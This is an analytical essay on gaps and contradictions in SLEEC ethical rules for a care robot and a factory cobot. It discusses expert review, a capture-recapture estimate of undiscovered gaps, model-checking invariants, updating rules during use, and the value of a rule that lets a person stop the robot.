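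A missing exception is more dangerous than a missing rule. If no rule covers a patient who falls in the corridor, the robot's ordinary software has to deal with the fall, as it would without any SLEEC rules. The patient is no worse off, provided that the staff don't assume the rules cover falls. S2a, however, has no exception for low blood sugar, so the enforcer will oblige the robot to encourage a patient whose blood sugar is low. This obligation overrides tasks that the robot has already planned, so the robot might behave worse than one without the rule.

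De Sanctis and colleagues reply that they followed the iterative method and had experts review the rules. They add that people can update the rules while the robot is in use.

Iteration helps a team find missing exceptions. In the curtain example, the team would not have noticed that a refusal could distress the user if it had not re-examined the rule after adding the privacy clause. Iteration is less useful for finding missing rules, because each round starts from a rule that already exists. The stopping point is also subjective, since a team stops when it runs out of concerns, and a team of people with similar backgrounds will run out sooner.

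Expert review helps for the same reason that a second reader finds more typing errors. The four interviews added a rule for tired patients, so the first draft had at least one gap. They don't show how many gaps are left. One could estimate this if two people reviewed the same draft independently. If one finds n₁ missing situations, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, a rough estimate of the total is:

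```
N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m
```

Suppose a nurse finds 12 gaps and an ethicist finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 gaps. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Reviewers with the same training tend to notice the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so it would be best to choose people from different professions. The team could not have made this estimate from its interviews because it changed the draft after each one.

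Automated analysis can also find gaps in a set of rules, if people first write down what must never happen. After an automated analysis of the University of Toronto's *CSI Cobot*, a published set of rules for a factory robot that works beside people, the people involved proposed seven more rules to deal with six concerns. For example, the original rules required the robot to account for unpredictable human behaviour but didn't specify what it should do when someone behaved unpredictably.

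The added rules may contradict each other. If a person does something unpredictable and the robot has a free route, one new rule requires it to stop and another requires it to move away from the person. A third requires it to ask for permission, and a fourth prohibits it from moving once it has asked. In the formal version, "move away from human" and "robot moving" are separate events, so a checker may not detect the contradiction unless someone states that moving away is a kind of moving. Adding rules to fill a gap is therefore a reason to check the whole ruleset again.

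The same approach would work for the care robot. The model already needs an input for low glucose because of rule S4, which governs snacks between meals. With simplified names, an engineer could add this invariant:

```
not (lowGlucose and outObligation(id(encourage)))
```

A model checker should quickly find a counterexample in which a patient with low glucose is exercising, complains of being tired and has not asked for silence. But the check covers only the concerns that people have listed, so someone has to think of low glucose first.

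Updating the rules during use is the most practical of the three replies. The software can replace the model without stopping the robot, so a hospital that discovers a gap in the rules could fix it the same day. This works well for minor problems that recur, such as a greeting that patients find rude, but a serious problem may harm the first patient before the hospital can update the rules.

Someone also has to notice the gap, because the Enforcer cannot. De Sanctis and colleagues say that signals from any phase can prompt a revision, but they don't describe how the hospital would collect them. Nurses and patients would need an easy way to report bad behaviour by the robot, and someone with the authority to change the rules would have to read the reports.

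Gaps can also come from the sensors, the planner or the robot's body, and changing the rules will not necessarily fix those. Troquard and colleagues, whose logic the Abstract State Machine follows, say that an ethical review of the entire system "remains essential" even when the rules are in place. The four interviews covered only the rules, so they were not such a review.

Some rules help in situations that nobody foresaw. One rule in the University of Toronto ruleset requires the robot to stop what it is doing when a person says stop. None of the care robot's nine rules lets patients stop it this way, although its ordinary software may. Such a rule wouldn't help an unconscious patient, but it would let a tired patient with low blood sugar end the robot's encouragement, even if nobody had thought of blood sugar when writing the rules.
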